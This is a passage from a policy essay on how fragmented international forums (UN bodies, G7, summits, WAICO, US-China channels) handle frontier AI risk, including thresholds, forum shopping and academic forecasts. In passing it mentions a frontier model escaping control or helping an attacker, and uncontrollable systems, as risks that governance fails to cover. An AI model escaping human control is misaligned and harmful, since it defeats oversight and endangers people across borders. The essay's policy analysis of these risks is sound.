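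The most practical arrangement would divide the work. Washington and Beijing could first agree on what a limit should measure, without settling its level. The testing institutes could then publish a common method and invite Chinese evaluators to try it on models that are already public. The Geneva summit could ask developers to report their results, and the UN panel could assess whether the measure tracks the intended dangers. Each forum's role would stay close to what it does now, so no government would have to accept a new international authority at the start.

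This plan depends heavily on the first step. If China did not take part, American companies would worry that a limit only helped their Chinese competitors. The American companies' promises would also remain voluntary without the US government's involvement, and could collapse when one company fell behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far addressed their proposals mostly to other developers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to a common limit.

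### Whether a gap is worse than a conflict

Someone mainly concerned with preventing a catastrophe might worry more about missing rules than contradictory ones. When two rules conflict, a developer usually still has to obey one of them, and governments learn of the problem from its complaints. When there is no rule, the developer can take a dangerous step without breaking a promise or having to inform anyone abroad. On this view, a governance system without limits and compliance checks is worse than one in which governments openly argue over them.

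United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* adds that differences between jurisdictions can set off a race to the bottom, with developers moving to wherever the safety rules are weakest. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a frontier developer that has moved. The EU's rules apply to any model a company offers in Europe, wherever it was trained, so a developer could not escape the rules just by moving. It could instead delay its European release, but that would keep the model from Europeans without making it safer for anyone else.

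A gap also has an advantage over an open conflict, because governments can fill it without asking anyone to give up an existing rule. Open conflicts can become entrenched, as the one over plant genetic resources did. But a quick agreement could fill the gap badly. Participants in the April discussion warned that harmonisation can drift towards the lowest common denominator, and a weak international limit might give developers an excuse to resist stronger national ones.

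These are good arguments for designing a rule carefully, but they do not justify waiting indefinitely. On frontier risk, the gap is more serious than the contradictions, because the worst harms could occur before any rule exists, and some would be irreversible. The contradictions in 2026 interrupted access to two models for less than three weeks and made some allied testing less reliable. The gap leaves decisions about the most dangerous models to a few companies and their home governments.

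The gap and the conflicts also have a common cause. The United States rejects global governance of AI, China is outside the groups that test models, and neither wants to give the other information about its most capable systems. Diplomats can keep such disagreements out of their texts by not mentioning thresholds, limits or inspection. Part of the reason those texts do not contradict each other is that they leave out what governments could not agree on.

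## What separate forums have done for speed, ambition, participation and fairness

A single organisation might have left the same gaps on frontier risk, or might never have been created, so the gaps do not prove that having many forums was a mistake. Biermann and colleagues compare fragmented and integrated architectures on how quickly governments reach agreement, how ambitious the agreement is, how many actors take part, and how fair it is to weaker countries. On each of these, they found some scholars who favour small separate agreements and others who favour a large common one.

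### Speed

A small group of like-minded governments can usually agree faster than a global one. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. In AI, the G7 issued its code of conduct in October 2023, about five months after it launched the Hiroshima Process.

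However, a quick agreement suits the countries that wrote it, and others may not join. Biermann and colleagues add that it can give outsiders less reason to act. The Hiroshima code partly supports this concern. Dozens of governments that did not write the code have since supported it, but China has not. The code was also quick to write partly because it is voluntary, and the same seven governments might have needed much longer to agree on binding limits.

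### Ambition

Small groups can also agree to do more than large ones. Biermann and colleagues contrast "narrow-but-deep" agreements with "broad-but-shallow" ones that nearly everyone can sign. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries signed the declaration, while a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and planned to test models together.

But a small group is less likely to make a package deal, in which countries trade concessions on different subjects. Poorer countries want computing power and training, and some richer ones want support for safety measures, so a bargain is conceivable. Brookings recounts that in 2024 the UN advisory body and a draft of the Global Digital Compact proposed a fund for AI capacity-building that the UN Secretariat would manage. The General Assembly did not support it. Such a fund could have been one half of a bargain, but the forums that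 discussed thresholds had nothing similar to offer.

In climate models, small groups also do worse, because fewer countries must make deeper and more expensive cuts to reach the same target. This argument is weaker for AI because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the danger. The small groups that planned tests and thresholds were poorly suited to this because none of them included China.

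### Participation

Separate forums let more kinds of actors take part. A company can join a voluntary scheme without waiting for its government to sign a treaty. Zhipu AI, for example, made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although China did not agree to the ministers' statement there.

The same freedom allows forum shopping. Csernatoni warns that companies can choose which voluntary guidelines to follow, and some have. Meta and xAI made the Seoul commitments but did not submit reports to the OECD in 2025. Biermann and colleagues also discuss a race to the bottom, though they found only limited evidence of one in environmental policy.

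More forums do not necessarily bring in more countries either. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important collaborations. Many more countries attended the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, which is open to all states.

### Fairness

A regional agreement can address needs that a global one neglects. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 focuses on energy, broadband, data centres and skills, which received little attention at the Bletchley summit.

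Powerful states, however, gain most from a choice of forums, because they can take an issue elsewhere or found a new body. In large negotiations, weaker countries can form coalitions such as the Group of 77. Biermann and colleagues quote Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that powerful states have "increasingly turned to fragmentation to maintain their control". In February 2026 the United States lost the vote on the UN scientific panel by 117 to 2. By September it had its own channel with China for AI incidents, which excludes the other 116 countries that had outvoted it.

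Weaker states can sometimes use the choice between forums too, as Kazakhstan did when it joined both Pax Silica and WAICO in the summer of 2026. But a country without Kazakhstan's minerals and energy would have less to bargain with.

Biermann and colleagues found no convincing argument for conflictive fragmentation, which they think generally does more harm than good. They think cooperative fragmentation can have significant drawbacks and benefits, but they don't settle which are greater, so that has to be judged case by case. They consider synergistic fragmentation often a realistic second-best, because fully universal architectures hardly exist outside theory. They base these conclusions on a review of other scholars' arguments, many of them predictions about climate policy, rather than on measurements of how each type performed.

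### What Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected in 2020

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, asked whether AI governance should remain fragmented or move into a central body. They argued that a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist in the meantime. The table compares what happened with this expectation and the more specific ones in the conference version of their paper.

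| Expectation in 2020 | Record by December 2026 | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation will probably persist for now | Governments have created several more forums and no core institution | Yes |
| Central institutions are slow to set up | UN members promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and appointed it 17 months later | Partly; the Kyoto Protocol took 11 years to negotiate and enter into force, but the panel makes no rules |
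| Strict rules deter members, and wide membership weakens rules | The New Delhi declaration has 91 endorsers and imposes no duties | Yes |
| The states that lead in AI may be the most averse to global regulation | The United States rejects global governance; China supports a UN role | For the United States |
| Leading companies may take part in some forums and not others | Five of the 16 companies that made commitments at Seoul reported to the OECD in 2025 | Yes |
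| Meetings in many places will strain civil society groups | More than 1,000 organisations from outside government attended the Geneva Dialogue, at unknown cost to them | Unclear |

The first forecast was the easiest to get right, since almost any outcome short of a world AI organisation would have confirmed it. The trade-off between strict rules and wide membership is more informative, because it has appeared at forums with very different hosts and purposes.

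Cihon and colleagues also proposed monitoring three outcomes, which they called conflict, coordination and catalyst. Researchers would survey experts, map the links between institutions and use software to look for contradictions between texts. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could review the results regularly.

Conflict means how much the institutions' principles and outputs oppose one another. The AI forums' texts have conflicted little with one another. The sharper clashes have been between American policy and texts that the United States had accepted.

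American allies have coordinated a fair amount, both through joint projects and through rules that reinforce one another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that G7 leaders promised in 2024 to make their approaches to AI governance work together better. They also mentioned deeper cooperation among their safety institutes, which later took part in three joint tests, none of which included China.

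The results are worst on the catalyst question, which is whether the institutions organise themselves to fill gaps. The US-China incident channel may help with AI-enabled cyber warfare, which the 2020 conference paper listed as an uncovered problem. But no forum sets limits on machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, another problem on that list.

Six years is admittedly a short trial, but governments cannot count on having as long for frontier AI as they had for trade. Cihon and colleagues note that separate trade agreements came together in the WTO only after decades of forum shopping and inaction.

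They also warned that centralisation might solve the wrong problem, because the real obstacle could be geopolitical. This now looks like their best point, since the United States opposed a UN panel that is not allowed to recommend policies and would hardly have accepted a central regulator.

### The case for many forums

Brookings makes the most optimistic case for a dispersed system. It cites the speed of change and the range of expertise that AI governance requires. It also draws a comparison with the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails because traffic can be rerouted. It argues that overlapping forums would provide similar backup and serve as natural experiments that show which approaches succeed.

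The comparison is limited because AI forums have no duty to continue work that another forum drops, whereas internet traffic can take another route because the networks follow common protocols. When the Paris summit abandoned the work on thresholds, no other forum took it over. Experiments are also of little use unless someone compares the results, which is difficult when companies' reports are general and nobody checks them.

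Brookings supports its case with the burst of activity after ChatGPT, when governments produced the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and an American set of company commitments within months. But most of the same forums existed in 2025 and 2026, when they produced much less on frontier risk. The difference was mainly in what the leading governments wanted, so having separate forums explains only part of what happened in 2023.

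Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a more cautious case. It gives three reasons to prefer several institutions:

- AI governance involves different tasks, which suit different bodies.
- Governments can choose the members to fit the task, with everyone present for some subjects and a few capable states for others.
- Work can begin through non-binding agreements while treaties are still impossible.

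The paper also names the main drawbacks of separate forums. It recommends that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset to limit gaps and incoherence. To limit forum shopping and rival bodies, it recommends wider participation on some issues, and it praises Britain for inviting China to Bletchley.

Governments followed this advice only in part. They share principles, but these are too general to assign anyone a task. China joined the summits but not the work on testing or thresholds. The paper wanted the institutions to perform four functions. Scientific assessment has gone best, and sharing AI's benefits has attracted the most forums. Standards have advanced mainly among allies, and collective security depends largely on one new channel between two governments.

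Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 forecasts, has since written a book on how to design such a system. According to *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a summary of the book by the Institute for Law & AI, where Maas works, many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics. Chesterman (2026) objects in his review of the book, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, that institutional design cannot be separated from power. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but the states and companies that could act may have little reason to.

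Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. Companies still decide what to build, how quickly and with which safeguards. This objection applies to Brookings and Carnegie too, because a better network of forums would not by itself give any forum authority over developers.

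States still have power over AI. The American order of June 2026 stopped two frontier models worldwide, and Chesterman accepts that governments retain great power over markets and chips. But the governments with this power have different aims and no common plan. Chesterman also argues that major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis, as with the creation of the UN after the Second World War. If so, designs made now may matter most as drafts that governments can use after a serious accident.

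### Managing fragmentation instead of ending it

Other writers do not particularly welcome fragmentation but think governments and companies should get used to it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules to shape AI's future. It bases this on the view that AI governance increasingly happens where organisations use the technology, such as in banks, hospitals and city governments. The argument is reasonable for credit decisions, which a bank can adapt to local law, but it helps little with frontier risk, because a model that escapes control or helps an attacker can harm people in countries whose laws never applied to its developer.

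Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise broadly agreed that the growing number of instruments is not in itself the problem. Some of the apparent divergence may come from governments moving in the same direction at different speeds. But several participants pointed out that reconciling overlapping requirements is hardest for small organisations and public bodies. A large developer can hire lawyers to follow every forum, so a system it finds flexible may be a serious burden for others.

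Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a proposal from the Geneva meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of interoperability by 2027. Countries could begin with shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that can be used across borders.

This programme is sensible because it needs little political agreement. However, Chatham House concedes that the programme could not bind the United States or China, and that poor handling could cause further fragmentation. The inability to bind those two countries is a severe limitation for frontier risk. The programme could still produce a definition of an AI incident that they might later adopt.

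Li Yan, a researcher at a Chinese foreign policy institute, proposes a Chinese version of this approach in the first issue of a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. Li describes a large gap between the governance that AI requires and what institutions supply, and wants "small cooperation" to drive larger mechanisms. Li also calls for scientifically defined risk thresholds and red lines. Ministers at Seoul wanted similar thresholds. But Seoul was also small cooperation, and it has not led to anything larger on thresholds, so the approach needs a forum that will carry the work forward.

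### Rival blocs and excluded countries

The most pessimistic assessments describe a world dividing into camps. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that "small cliques" increasingly write exclusive rules, and that restricted information channels have severely limited risk assessment across borders. This criticism has some basis, since the testing network has no Chinese member, but it covers only one side of the problem, because China has also founded an organisation that the United States has not joined.

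*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* tries to measure the division. The study codes 15 bodies and texts for how strongly each emphasises certain principles, and calculates an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scores +2, the UN's panel and Dialogue score 0, and the EU's AI Act scores −2. The study concludes that a second pole is forming around development and sovereignty, and that WAICO is its first standing organisation.

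Part of this result comes from the formula, which subtracts safety from development. A body that strongly supports both therefore gets the same score as one that ignores both, and the two aims look like opposites even where a government can pursue them together. The study also scored WAICO from announcements made before the treaty existed. The more persuasive evidence is a simpler count from the same data, in which none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies puts development at the centre of its agenda but six of the other seven do.

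The study predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and share few members with GPAI. The signatures since July fit this fairly well, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD partnership that absorbed GPAI. The study's preferred reading is that WAICO will work mostly as a place where developing countries form a common position to take into wider forums, which is a milder role than talk of blocs suggests.

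For many of these countries, exclusion is a more immediate problem than rivalry. The UN has given them a regular seat, which partly addresses the complaint about participation. But Chatham House points out that countries without their own chips and models face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A seat in Geneva does not change that dependence or give them a say in talks between the United States and China.

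### Facts, scope and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. If WAICO and Pax Silica adopted incompatible technical standards, or their members stopped attending common forums, the writers who see blocs would have a much stronger case. If independent auditors found that voluntary commitments had changed companies' conduct, Csernatoni's criticism of summits as "pageantry" would be weaker. Evidence could also show whether dispersed forums can fill gaps without central direction, and so far the evidence on frontier risk suggests they cannot.

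Other disputes arise because writers define the issue area differently. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts fragmentation, while Chesterman worries about the absence of red lines. Both could be right, because the Council is discussing how organisations adopt AI and Chesterman has uncontrollable systems in mind. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that attempts to govern commercial and strategic AI together, through safety summits or limits on computing power, face obstacles that diplomacy and institutional design cannot remove. That seems too pessimistic after September 2026, when two strategic rivals agreed on an incident channel, though outside any general regime.

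The remaining disagreements are about values. Tanner and colleagues report a dispute over whether technical standards should include human rights requirements. One participant feared that this would destroy the consensus that standards depend on, and others replied that standards must take account of human rights law. More facts would help, but people would still disagree about how much consensus is worth giving up to protect a right.

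The same is true of a possible deal between the United States and China on limits for frontier models. It might reduce the danger sooner than any other agreement, but it would leave out every other government. Someone who cares most about preventing a catastrophe would probably accept it, while someone who thinks everyone exposed to a risk should have a say in it might not.
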